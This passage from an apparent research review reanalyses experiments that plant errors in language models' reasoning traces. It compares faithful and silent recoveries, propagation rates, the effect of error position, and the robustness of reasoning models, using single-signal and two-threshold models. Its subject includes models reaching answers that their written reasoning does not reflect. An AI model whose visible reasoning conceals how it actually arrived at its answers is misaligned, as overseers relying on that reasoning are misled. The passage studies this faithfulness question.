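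These objections have changed how psychologists assess evidence for two processes. In *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019) reanalysed experiments that others had cited as evidence for two kinds of reasoning or two systems for learning categories. They plotted each experiment's two measures against each other and tested whether all the conditions could lie on a single curve that only rises or only falls. For many of the dissociations they could, so one underlying variable was enough to explain the results.

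### Why the two recovery rates are not independent

CAV's score on abstract words placed no limit on the score for concrete words. The recovery experiments are different, because each edited trace has exactly one of three outcomes:

no recovery + faithful recovery + unfaithful recovery = 100%

If one rate rises, at least one of the others must fall.

On ASDiv, GPT-4's faithful recovery rate was 39.0 percentage points higher with large errors than with small ones. GPT-4 had failed to recover from only 24.6% of the small errors, so even if all of those failures had become faithful recoveries, the unfaithful recovery rate would still have had to fall by 14.5 points. It fell by 17.1 points, and most of that fall was therefore an arithmetic consequence of the rise in faithful recovery.

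Memory researchers have faced the same problem. In some experiments, people who recognise a word from an earlier list say whether they "remember" seeing it or just "know" it was there. Donaldson (1996), in *The role of decision processes in remembering and knowing*, discusses an experiment by Tulving in which "remember" responses fell from 67% after one day to 47% after eight days, while "know" responses rose from 15% to 28%. Donaldson showed that a single memory signal could produce this pattern, even though it looks like evidence for two kinds of memory. People would say "remember" when the signal is strong and "know" when it is weaker but still strong enough for them to recognise the word. As memories fade, some words would move from the "remember" range into the "know" range.

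*The dimensionality of the remember-know task* (Dunn, 2008) later analysed data from 37 studies and found little or no evidence that the two responses required more than one dimension. The analysis covered only comparisons in which people's standards for giving each response stayed the same.

### A single signal with two thresholds

Donaldson's explanation can be adapted to error recovery. Yee and colleagues did not test this explanation. The calculations below are ours, based on their published tables.

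Suppose that an error produces a signal inside the model that something is wrong. The strength of this signal varies from trace to trace in a bell curve with mean m and a standard deviation of 1. If the signal is above a threshold a, the model recovers. If it is also above a higher threshold b, the model corrects the error in a way that a reader can follow. Then

P(recover) = Φ(m − a)

P(faithful) = Φ(m − b)

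P(unfaithful) = Φ(m − a) − Φ(m − b)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A more obvious error increases m but leaves the thresholds where they were.

GPT-4 recovered from 75.4% of small errors on ASDiv, and did so faithfully in 46.9% of traces. These rates give m − a = 0.688 and m − b = −0.077, so the thresholds are 0.765 apart. With large errors, the faithful rate was 86.0%, which gives m − b = 1.079. If the thresholds stayed fixed, the signal must have increased by 1.156. That raises m − a to 1.844 and predicts a total recovery rate of Φ(1.844) = 96.7%. The actual rate was 97.4%. The predicted drop in the unfaithful rate was from 28.5% to 10.8%, and it fell to 11.4%.

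In this explanation, a stronger signal turns some failures into unfaithful recoveries and some unfaithful recoveries into faithful ones. With GPT-4's thresholds on ASDiv, the rate of unfaithful recovery rises until the model recovers from about 65% of errors, then falls. This turning point is never below a 50% recovery rate, however far apart the thresholds are.

This may explain why larger errors made both kinds of recovery more frequent in two comparisons with GPT-4, since the model recovered from well under 50% of small errors in each.

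A single signal can change the ratio of faithful to unfaithful recoveries, so a significant difference between the two kinds in the regression tests is not evidence against one. On ASDiv, a single signal should raise the ratio from 1.6 to 8.0, and the observed ratio rose to 7.5.

### Where the single signal fails

The match for GPT-4 is less impressive because, once the faithful rate was set at 86.0%, the total could only lie between 86% and 100%. Calculating the faithful rate from the total recovery rate is a harder test, since the faithful rate could lie anywhere between zero and the total. The table shows the results of this calculation for large errors, using thresholds fitted to the small ones. It leaves out GPT-4 on MultiArith because the model recovered from every large error there, so the calculation has no finite solution.

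| Model and problem set | Total recovery, small to large errors | Faithful rate, small errors | Calculated faithful rate, large errors | Observed faithful rate, large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ASDiv | 75.4% to 97.4% | 46.9% | 88.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4, SVAMP | 72.8% to 93.8% | 51.8% | 83.5% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 79.0% to 97.8% | 50.7% | 88.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude, MultiArith | 67.4% to 96.5% | 4.9% | 38.5% | 3.1% |
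| Llama, MultiArith | 45.5% to 91.7% | 6.6% | 49.6% | 17.6% |

The explanation fits GPT-4 reasonably well but fails badly for the other models. If a stronger signal had caused all of Claude's additional recoveries, more than a third of traces should have contained a correction that a reader could follow, but only 3.1% did. With Claude's thresholds, the explanation also allows an unfaithful rate of at most 71%, but the rate reached 93.4%.

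GPT-4's results for different kinds of error do not fit a single distance between the thresholds either. On ASDiv, the thresholds have to be about 1.5 apart for copying errors, 0.6 for calculation errors and 1.05 for propagated errors. The distance for calculation errors differs from each of the others by more than three standard errors, if the traces are treated as independent. With the thresholds that fit calculation errors, GPT-4 should have recovered faithfully from 91% of copying errors, but it did so from 67%.

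These figures depend on the assumption that the signal follows a bell curve. The test proposed by Dunn and Kirsner does not, but it has to use suitable measures. The unfaithful rate is unsuitable because it can rise and then fall as a single signal gets stronger. The total and faithful rates are suitable because, with fixed thresholds, a stronger signal can only increase them. Claude's results for the warning and the typing errors then show a reversed association in every problem set:

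| Problem set | Baseline: total / faithful | With warning: total / faithful | With typing errors: total / faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 69.2% / 2.8% | 75.5% / 16.7% | 100.0% / 0.4% |
| ASDiv | 70.1% / 2.5% | 73.5% / 14.7% | 99.5% / 0.5% |
| SVAMP | 62.5% / 3.7% | 75.1% / 12.3% | 98.5% / 0.7% |
| GSM8K | 69.6% / 3.2% | 76.8% / 15.9% | 98.6% / 1.4% |

Both rates were higher with the warning than at baseline. With typing errors, the total was even higher, but the faithful rate was close to zero. No single signal with fixed thresholds can produce this pattern, whatever the shape of its distribution.

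In all four sets, Llama also recovered more often with typing errors than with the warning, but it recovered faithfully less often. For GPT-4, the clearest case is on MultiArith, where adding typing errors to traces with calculation errors raised its total recovery rate from 77.7% to 87.4% and its faithful recovery rate from 68.4% to 83.0%. With copying errors and no typing errors, its total rate was 99.3% but its faithful rate was only 72.5%.

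*Signal-detection models as tools for interpreting judgements of recollections* (Hirshman, Lanning and colleagues, 2002) argues that results are strong evidence for several memory processes if they contradict a model with one signal and two thresholds, but not if they merely fit several processes. By that standard, these comparisons support Yee and colleagues' account better than GPT-4's response to larger errors does. But a change in either threshold would also produce these results, and a threshold for writing a correction affects when the model writes one, not how it finds the right answer.

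### Explanations that remain

Models may have two routes to the answer, as Yee and colleagues propose. A model might notice the error and correct it in the text, or ignore the wrong step and take the answer from somewhere else, such as the question or a calculation it has already done internally. This fits the results for copying errors, especially with GPT-3.5, which rarely recovered unless there was a number to copy. It explains less directly why a warning made Claude's recoveries more open, although the warning might have led Claude to use the written route more often.

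Another possibility is that there is **one way of detecting errors and a separate decision about whether to write about them**. If s is the probability that a recovering model makes the correction visible, then

P(faithful) = s × P(recover)

For Claude on MultiArith, s was 4% at baseline, 22% with the warning and 0.4% with typing errors. The warning had a modest effect on how often Claude recovered and a large effect on how often it showed the correction, as we would expect if it mainly affected the decision to write the correction down. The typing errors may have lowered s because there is less reason to comment on one more mistake in a text full of them. For GPT-4 on ASDiv, s rose from 62% with small errors to 88% with large ones, so in that model the decision would also have to depend on how obvious the error was.

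Another possibility is that there is **one signal, but the thresholds change with the context**. For example, the warning might lower the threshold for writing a correction. This explanation can fit any combination of total and faithful rates, because it has two adjustable distances for the two rates in each condition. A good fit is therefore uninformative unless researchers can say in advance how the thresholds should move. For Claude on MultiArith, the distance between the thresholds would have to grow from 2.1 with small errors to 3.7 with large ones. This would mean that Claude became less inclined to show a correction, relative to making one, as the error became more obvious, and there is no clear reason to expect that.

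These explanations can also be combined. A model with two routes might still need a further step that determines whether the text mentions an error, and different models may work differently. The published rates exclude some possibilities but don't settle the matter. Chater argues similarly, in the case of brain damage, that double dissociation is not a general method for discovering modules, but that even a single dissociation is useful if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it.

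### How to tell them apart

A better experiment would use many error sizes instead of two, while keeping the prompt, the position of the error and the message format the same. If a single signal with fixed thresholds explains the results, the total and faithful rates should form one rising curve when plotted against each other. Researchers could then add the warning or the typing errors and check whether the results still fall on that curve. Newell and Dunn (2008) recommend this method, called state-trace analysis, over the usual inference from dissociation.

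Researchers should also have the model continue each edited trace many times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, rather than once as Yee and colleagues did. This would show whether the errors a model corrects most reliably are also the ones it corrects most openly. They should be if a single signal with fixed thresholds controls both the correction and whether the text shows it, but they need not be if a separate mechanism determines whether the model writes about the error.

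An experimenter could test that decision directly by giving the same model the same trace in two formats, as an unfinished message to continue and as a finished message to follow with a new one. If the format mainly affects whether the model comments on the error, the faithful recovery rate should change while the total recovery rate stays about the same. The comparison would also show how much of the difference between GPT-4 and Claude came from their APIs.

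Problems that a model can solve only by writing a trace would help test whether there are two mechanisms. If silent recoveries depend on an answer the model already had, they should become rare on these problems, while explicit recoveries should remain common. Gao found that GPT-4 often recovered on such problems, but Gao did not separate silent recoveries from explicit ones. New problems would also help, because the model could not have memorised their answers.

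The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict about the model's activations. If a silent recovery comes from a route that ignores the written step, it may not require any signal that the step is wrong. If it comes from an error signal too weak to produce a comment, that signal should be stronger than in traces where the model carried the error through, but weaker than in explicit recoveries. If the decision to comment is separate, the signal could be equally strong in silent and explicit recoveries. Researchers would need to measure the signal before the model writes the correction, since a comment about an error would itself make the error easier to detect.

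## When does a model carry a wrong step through to its answer?

Yee and colleagues tested only maths word problems. Jia and Mu used questions that varied widely in difficulty, and their main model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, carried the error through to a wrong answer about ten times as often on the hardest set as on the easiest. They attribute almost all of the explained variation to difficulty. But their figures show that the kind of error can also matter a great deal, at least when the model needs the altered number and can't easily recalculate it.

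### One altered step at a time

Jia and Mu took questions from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), and kept the 7,691 that Gemma answered correctly in three or more steps. They altered the step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the trace, deleted everything after it and made the model continue.

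On GSM8K, they changed a number or swapped an operator, such as a plus for a minus. On the other two datasets, they inserted five kinds of text error: confidently asserting a wrong answer, ruling out the right one, reversing a conclusion, adding a misleading analogy, or contradicting a fact. For example, they replaced a step about mitochondria with a claim that the answer was clearly the Golgi apparatus.

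This produced 21,238 continuations from Gemma, which another language model, the judge, labelled. Whether a continuation is labelled silent bypass or self-correction depends heavily on the judge's instructions, so Jia and Mu base their main conclusions only on propagation. The table gives the percentage of planted errors that ended in a wrong answer, with the model's ordinary accuracy on each set in brackets.

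| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Automatic scoring marked some of Gemma's right answers on BIG-Bench Hard wrong, which inflated its error propagation rate there, but the order of the three sets stayed the same after people checked. Llama was less accurate than Gemma and propagated more errors on every set, as one would expect if propagation depends on how hard a task is for the particular model.

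The DeepSeek model, which learned to reason by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1, does not fit the pattern, because it carried few of the planted errors through to its answers despite its low accuracy. But Jia and Mu planted the errors in the numbered steps that this model writes after its long reasoning trace, when it may already have worked out the answer. They also had it always choose the most probable token, and it then solved 38.5% of the GSM8K problems, compared with about 85% in published tests. Its accuracy here is therefore not a reliable measure of how hard the questions are for it.

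A wrong answer does not prove that the model used the planted step, since any disturbance might have caused it. To test for use of the step, Jia and Mu measured how many of the tokens introduced by the error reappeared in the continuation. On GSM8K, propagating continuations reused 37.6% of them and silent bypasses 27.4%. On MMLU, the figures were 3.8% and 1.9%. The differences are in the expected direction but modest.

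### Separating difficulty from the kind of error

GSM8K had only numerical errors and the other two datasets had only text errors, so the difference in the first row of the table could come from the dataset or the type of error. Jia and Mu made several comparisons to separate these two causes.

All five kinds of text error propagated more often on BIG-Bench Hard than on MMLU, by 13 to 24 percentage points. Propagation also varied widely between MMLU subjects, even though every question has four options and Jia and Mu used the same kinds of error in every subject. The propagation rate was 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma's accuracy was 93%, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%. Accuracy and propagation were only loosely related in the middle of the range. Gemma was more accurate in high-school physics than in electrical engineering (67% against 60%) but propagated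 more errors in physics (35.2% against 25.8%).

Lucky guesses could account for part of this trend. Random guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, not far below Gemma's 36% in college mathematics. Jia and Mu kept only the questions that Gemma got right, and many of its right answers in that subject may have been guesses that almost any change to the trace would have altered.

Guessing is a much less likely explanation when the model has to produce a number. For that case, Jia and Mu added the two missing combinations of task and error. They planted text errors, rewritten to assert a wrong number, in GSM8K traces, and numerical errors in multistep arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task.

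| Kind of error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text error | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of error propagated more often on the harder task. The kind of error Jia and Mu planted made little difference to the propagation rate on GSM8K, but it made a 46-point difference on multistep arithmetic.

The top row also slightly overstates the contrast. The 3.9% combines swapped operators, which propagated in 2.6% of cases and made up nearly four fifths of the edits, with changed numbers, which propagated in 8.6%. If a swap turns "5 + 3 = 8" into "5 − 3 = 8", the model can carry on with the 8 and get the right answer without having recovered from anything. Jia and Mu report a sixteenfold rise, but the rise from 8.6% for changed numbers to 64.5% is about sevenfold.

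A changed number seems to do the most damage when the model needs it for the next calculation and cannot easily recover the right value. On GSM8K, the model can often copy the number from the question or redo a simple sum, but this is harder with a long arithmetic expression. A text error in the same expression may leave all the intermediate results intact, so the model can continue calculating. In two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, evaluating true-or-false expressions and counting objects, changed numbers propagated slightly less often than text errors. Jia and Mu suggest that the numbers were irrelevant in those tasks.

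Llama carried numerical errors through to its answer in about 12% of cases on GSM8K and 78% on multistep arithmetic. The matching test with text errors failed because, in 97.7% of cases, Llama treated the planted assertion as a final answer and stopped writing.

### What "98.8% of explained deviance" means

Jia and Mu also combined all the Gemma experiments, 28,584 continuations in total, in a logistic regression. If p is the probability of propagation, the model is

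log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ · kind + β₂ · difficulty + β₃ · kind × difficulty

where "kind" is numerical or text, and "difficulty" is a rank from GSM8K (easiest) through MMLU and the rest of BIG-Bench Hard to multistep arithmetic (hardest). Deviance measures how badly such a model fits the data, and it falls as the predictions improve. Adding the kind of error reduced it by 29.4, adding difficulty by another 3,567.0, and adding the interaction by 13.8. Difficulty therefore supplied 3,567.0 of a total improvement of about 3,610, or 98.8%.

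This is a share of the improvement, not of all the variation in the data. Based on the propagation rates Jia and Mu report, the deviance must have been about 32,000 before any of the three terms was added. Together the terms explain roughly 11% of it. No model could explain all of it, because a single outcome is uncertain even when its probability is known to be exactly 30%. But most individual outcomes are hard to predict even when the task and the kind of error are known.

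The 98.8% also depends on how many continuations each experiment contributed. Numerical errors in multistep arithmetic, where the kind of error matters most, make up only 939 of the 28,584 continuations. If the four combinations in the table above were weighted equally, difficulty would account for about 64% of the explained deviance, even if it entered the regression first. The kind of error and its interaction with difficulty would account for the other 36%.

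The difficulty ranks are also a rough measure, because they stand for everything that differs between the question sets, including subject and answer format. Multistep arithmetic ranks as the hardest task, yet text errors propagated less often there than on MMLU. Jia and Mu show that difficulty's share stays above 96% regardless of the order of the terms or whether multistep arithmetic has its own rank, but those checks use the same unbalanced data. The direct comparisons are better evidence that difficulty matters, and they don't support treating the kind of error as negligible.

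### Other kinds of error, and larger models

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) kept the question set fixed and varied the error and the model. They gave 13 models the opening steps of solutions from the GSM8K dataset, rather than steps the models had written, and asked them to finish. They compared accuracy on 100 problems with and without each of five kinds of alteration to those steps.

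| Alteration | Example | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in an equation | 42 + 14 = 54 | −18.0 points |
| Changed unit | 240 minutes becomes 14,400 seconds | −8.6 points |
| False claim credited to the problem's author | "The problem author thinks 14 − 12 = 4" | −2.8 points |
| Missing steps | The solution jumps to "Therefore, the answer is:" | −2.2 points |
| Irrelevant extra text | Remarks about a character's birth year | −0.4 points |

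The false claim did little harm, probably because the correct equation stayed in the text beside it. The changed units are not really errors, since 14,400 seconds is 240 minutes. Some questions also do not specify a unit, so part of that loss may come from marking a correct quantity wrong.

Wrong equations hurt small models most. Accuracy fell from 80% to 22% for Ministral 3B, from 95% to 39% for Gemma 3 4B and from 96% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B. It fell from 99% to 92% for GPT 5.2 and from 99% to 96% for Qwen3 235B, and it rose by one point for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. With 100 problems per condition, differences of a few points may be chance, but the small models' drops are far too large to be.

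Aravindan and Kejriwal define robustness as accuracy with the alteration divided by accuracy without it. They estimated that for each tenfold increase in parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), robustness rose by 0.19 for wrong equations, 0.07 for changed units and at most 0.03 for the other alterations. The exact figures are unreliable because the sizes of the closed models are guesses and larger models also differ from smaller ones in their training.

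The models also differed in how openly they recovered. When the text gave $40 − $7 as $89, Gemini 3 Flash used $33 and wrote that the solution had a typo. Mistral Large first wrote that it would review the solution and correct any mistakes, then used $33 without identifying the error, so a reader would have to find it.

Llama-3.1-8B lost 35 points here, although it propagated only 12.4% of numerical errors on GSM8K in Jia and Mu's experiment. One likely reason is the mix of errors, since an incorrect result does more harm than a swapped operator. Asking the model to finish a given solution may also have made it more likely to continue from the solution's errors than to correct them. The propagation rate therefore depends heavily on the test, even for the same model and question set.

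### Early and late errors

Gemma carried through 33.5% of the errors that Jia and Mu planted a quarter of the way into a trace, 27.4% of those planted halfway and 22.5% of those planted at three quarters. The rate fell partly because a later error leaves fewer steps that can build on the wrong value. Gemma carried through 41.0% of errors with nine or more steps left, but only 19.7% of those with one or two left.

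Among errors with three or four steps left, the rate no longer declines from early to late errors. It was 29.4% for early errors, 23.1% for middle ones and 30.6% for late ones. But these groups contain traces of very different lengths. A trace with three or four steps left at the quarter mark has four or five steps in total, while one with the same number left at the three-quarter mark has about 12 to 16. BIG-Bench Hard also had a high rate, 38.1%, among the late errors in this group. Jia and Mu did not have enough data to fully separate the effects of position, remaining steps and difficulty.

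*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes an extreme case of the mechanical effect in models that complete a task through a sequence of calls to software tools. In four-step sequences, Llama 3.3 70B made only seven errors, and six of them came in the last step, where there were no later steps to affect. The model's errors therefore seemed not to propagate, but a measurable loss appeared in six-step sequences.

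A model also has more chances to make new mistakes when more steps remain. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which examines natural errors in tasks that require tracking a changing state, a step was wrong 8.9% of the time after a wrong step and 3.1% of the time after a right one. The first error did not necessarily cause the second, because a difficult problem can cause both.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, report the opposite effect of position. They planted numerical errors in four-step GSM8K solutions by Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy fell by 14.6 points when the error was in step 2, 29.6 in step 3 and 51.7 in step 4. They argue that a model becomes more committed to its reasoning as it approaches the answer. The last step is a special case, though, because the altered number there is often the answer itself, which the model only has to repeat. Jia and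 Mu's errors all came before that point. This doesn't explain the rise from step 2 to step 3, but the paper's appendix gives drops of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points for numerical errors at the same three positions, which is almost no effect of position. Because the two sets of figures conflict, the result is weak evidence that late errors are worse.

### When the model cannot write any more

In all these experiments except those that altered the final step, the model could recover in the text that followed. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, removed that opportunity. They altered one step, deleted the rest and immediately measured how strongly the model favoured the right answer. They calculated a margin from the scores that the model turns into next-token probabilities:

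m = (best score for the right answer − best score for anything else) / S

where S is the typical spread of the scores, which makes different models easier to compare. The influence of a step is then the percentage of the margin that disappears when the step is wrong:

influence = 100 × (m_correct − m_altered) / |m_correct|

Ye and colleagues tested three models on 100 samples from each of three tasks. On GSM8K, an altered step removed 96.7% of the margin for Llama-3.1-8B, 96.1% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61.5% for Gemma-2-9B. On logic puzzles about invented categories, it removed 84.3% for DeepSeek-Coder and 20.6% for Llama, but Gemma's margin grew by 52.5%. They infer that Gemma had already worked out the answers to these puzzles and that the written reasoning interfered. On a bracket-matching task, an altered step removed 12.5% of the margin or less for every model, though Gemma solved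 none of those problems when it wrote a full trace.

The paper concludes that a step's influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through a trace and that later steps contribute little. But if the GSM8K traces have eight steps, as the paper's table of peaks indicates, only three of the nine combinations of model and task peak within that range. Two peak at the last step, so there are no later steps over which the influence could fade.

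In this test, influence tends to grow through most of the trace, whereas Jia and Mu found that earlier errors did more harm. The two tests measure different things. Jia and Mu let an early error spread through later steps. Ye and colleagues ask for the answer immediately, when a late step may contain most of what the model needs. They also acknowledge that a step may show little influence because the steps before it were already enough to settle the answer.

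On GSM8K, an altered step removed 61.5% of Gemma's margin for the right answer when it had to answer at once, yet Gemma carried only 3.9% of numerical errors through when it could keep writing. The figures are not directly comparable, because a model can lose most of its margin and still prefer the right answer, and because Ye and colleagues measured only the first token of each number. But the contrast suggests that Gemma often needs the text after the error to get back to the right answer, even if that text never mentions the error. If so, in many silent recoveries the model did not have a finished answer all along.

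### Does the size of the error matter?

All three models that Yee and colleagues tested recovered more often when a number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1, but Jia and Mu found that the size of the error had almost no effect on whether Gemma recovered. The table gives the percentage of errors that Gemma carried through to its answer when Jia and Mu replaced a number n with a wrong one.

| Replacement for n | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
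|---|---|---|
| n + 1 | 6.1% | 68.1% |
| 2n | 5.9% | 66.4% |
| 2n + 3 | 8.6% | 64.5% |

The simplest explanation is that Jia and Mu's large errors were not very large. In the yogurt problem, their biggest change would turn 15 sets into 33, while Yee and colleagues' would turn them into 116. A model might accept 33 but reject 116. The error sizes in the two experiments overlap when the original number is large, but many of the numbers in grade-school problems are small.

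On GSM8K, Gemma already recovered from about 94% of the smallest errors, which also left little room for improvement on larger ones. In Yee and colleagues' experiment on the same question set, Llama 3 70B recovered from only 32% of small errors but 79% of large ones. Gemma could undo many edits by copying the right number from the question, which works equally well whether the wrong number is off by 1 or by 100.

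The rate had plenty of room to fall on multistep arithmetic, but it fell by less than four points. The lack of context may be one reason. In a problem about a shopping trip, 116 sets of yogurt is clearly absurd, but an intermediate result in a bare arithmetic expression could be almost any number. Even if the model detects the error, it might not recover if the calculation it has to redo is difficult for it.

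The models and the edits also differed. Gemma-2-9B is much smaller than Llama 3 70B and may be worse at judging whether a number is plausible. Yee and colleagues stopped the text at the wrong number, while Jia and Mu kept the rest of the altered step. In Jia and Mu's example, changing 3 apples to 7 also changes the total from 8 to 12, so the text contains a consistent calculation built on the wrong number. GPT-4 recovered far less often when a wrong value had appeared twice, and this kind of repetition could also hide how large an error is.

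The size of the error did affect how Gemma recovered. When Jia and Mu doubled a number on GSM8K instead of adding 1, the share of continuations labelled as self-correction rose from 14.1% to 21.8%, while silent bypass fell from 79.8% to 72.3%. GPT-4 also tended to recover more openly from larger errors. But the labels are a weak basis for comparison, because in the main experiment the judge labelled only 0.4% of changed-number cases on GSM8K as self-correction.

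Running both sets of changes on the same models would resolve much of the conflict. If adding 101 increased Gemma's recovery rate in word problems but not in bare arithmetic, that would point to plausibility as the explanation. If it made no difference in either, the explanation would more likely be the model or how much of the altered step remained in the text.

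## How do models trained to reason recover from errors?

Reasoning models write long traces and often stop to check their work, so they have more chances to repair a wrong step than Gemma had in Jia and Mu's experiment. They nearly always repair it when the problem is within their ability and the rest of the trace is sound. They recover much less often when the trace begins with a long stretch of bad reasoning, even though they still write many remarks such as "wait" and "let me check".

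### One edit in a sound trace

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Five were "R1-Distill" models, which imitate DeepSeek-R1 and include the 7B model that Jia and Mu tested. The others were Nemotron-8B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B. They used 600 competition maths problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. Every model had solved each problem once without interference.

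They cut each model's own trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, made one of seven edits there, and had the same model continue eight times with some randomness, which produced about 2.9 million continuations in total. A problem counts as majority-robust if at least five of the eight continuations end in the right answer. For example, if a model gets eight, five and four of the eight continuations right on three problems, two of the three problems are majority-robust, a score of 67%, although 17 of the 24 continuations (71%) are right.

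The measure hides moderate losses. If each continuation has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, at least five of eight will be right 99.5% of the time. A model could fail after one edit in ten and still look almost perfect. The paper's appendix gives the share of continuations that are right, which is more informative. This table shows that share for four of the models on the maths problems, with the edit at the 10% mark.

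| Edit | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B | EXAONE-Deep-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | 85.1% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Paraphrase of the trace so far | 79.1% | 81.3% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Random characters in a step | 80.2% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| Unrelated Wikipedia paragraph | 73.0% | 98.0% | 84.7% | 93.2% |
| Wrong step | 81.6% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
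| Invented mathematical fact | 82.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Opening of a trace on another topic | 82.5% | 91.8% | 96.6% | 48.7% |

The wrong steps did little harm. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, wrote both the correct and the wrong steps, so the first row is the baseline for the fifth. Across all nine models and five positions, accuracy was never more than four points lower after a wrong step than after a correct one. Irrelevant text and changes of style were more disruptive, though each affected only some of the models.

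Some of the "wrong" steps may have been correct. In the paper's worked example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The "wrong" step for this problem just restates that condition, so it is true. If Qwen2.5-32B often wrote true statements when asked for false ones, the results overstate how well the models recover. However, the invented fact for the same problem is false, and the models recovered from invented facts about as well as from wrong steps.

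### Position and model size

Von Recum and colleagues conclude that early edits do more damage, but in the 1.5B model a wrong step lowered the share of right answers by about three to four points throughout, compared with a correct step. Between the 10% and 90% marks, that share rose from 81.6% to 93.3% after a wrong step and from 85.1% to 96.2% after a correct one. A later cut keeps more of a trace that was already leading to the right answer, so the model has less left to get wrong. QwQ-32B was even right less often when a Wikipedia paragraph came late, with 84.7% right at the 10% mark and 76.5% at the 90% mark.

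The smallest model was usually the weakest, but larger models did not do better after every edit. After an early change of topic, fewer than half of EXAONE-Deep-32B's continuations were correct, compared with 82.5% of the 1.5B model's.

Von Recum and colleagues tested whether recovery depends more on the trace or on the model that continues it by having models continue each other's edited traces from the 30% mark. QwQ-32B was majority-robust on 97.1% of problems when continuing the 1.5B model's traces, compared with 99.3% when continuing its own. The 1.5B model reached only 67.1% with QwQ-32B's traces, barely more than the 65.3% with its own.

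On the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues also planted up to five wrong steps in the same trace, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning after each. Going from one wrong step to five lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy from 99.8% to 99.1%, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's from 95.0% to 88.1%, and the 1.5B model's from 63.4% to 45.6%. These figures are hard to compare with Jia and Mu's for BIG-Bench Hard, because von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models could solve.

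### What recovery costs

Even when a model still reaches the right answer, it may need a much longer trace to get there. Not counting the inserted text, traces were 9% to 32% longer than the original after a wrong step was inserted in eight of the nine models. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made them 229% longer on average, but much of that increase came from the 1.5B model and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose traces each grew by more than 600%. The increase for the other models was between 53% and 167%.

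Phi-4's traces also became about five times as long after a correct step from another model, so error correction can't explain the extra text. Phi-4 may write more after any interruption, or whenever it restarts in the middle of a trace.

### Doubt and paraphrasing

After many of the edits, the models wrote something like "Wait, no, that's not quite right." To measure this, von Recum and colleagues had a language model mark which of the next 20 sentences indicated that the earlier reasoning contained an error or irrelevant material. The judge marked 15.3% of sentences in unedited traces. The share rose sharply after an edit, especially after noise or misleading text, and returned to normal within about five sentences.

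The judge answered a question close to the definition of explicit recovery. But the results are average shares of sentences, so they don't show how many recoveries mentioned the error and how many were silent. In a validation set, the judge also wrongly marked 12% of the sentences that expressed no doubt, so many of the 15.3% could be false alarms.

The models also expressed doubt about correct text. When another model added a correct step to the two-digit problem, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and continued. This doubt starts a check, and whether the model changes anything depends on the result.

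Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. Qwen2.5-32B reworded everything up to the cut, which lowered the share of doubtful sentences to 6.8% in the reworded part and 7.6% in the model's continuation. GPT-5.1 judged 93 of 100 maths paraphrases equivalent to the originals, so lost content can explain only part of the large drops in accuracy below. The accuracy figures are for maths problems edited at the 10% mark, and the changes in length are averages over all five positions.

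| Model | Right after a correct step | Right after a paraphrase | Change in trace length after a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1% | 79.1% | −37% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 86.3% | −60% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3% | 77.9% | −61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0% | 81.3% | −62% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.8% | 83.2% | −35% |
| Nemotron-8B | 99.3% | 80.4% | +238% |
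| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 91.9% | 91.3% | +331% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6% | 99.5% | −22% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4% | 99.1% | −44% |

Von Recum and colleagues infer that without expressions of doubt, models lose a signal that helps them correct themselves, so they stop too early and make more mistakes. The results for the R1-Distill models fit this explanation. But QwQ-32B's traces became 44% shorter with almost no loss of accuracy, and Nemotron's became more than three times as long while its accuracy fell by 19 points.

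The paraphrase also changed the style of the trace, along with the doubt. An original trace might begin "Okay, so I need to solve this problem", followed by some hesitation, while the paraphrase begins "To solve this problem, I need to find", like a textbook solution. A model that continues in that style may write an ordinary short solution instead of a long exploratory trace. This would also explain why the harm was usually greatest at the 10% mark, where the paraphrase altered the least text but had the most influence on the rest of the trace.

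### When the trace begins badly

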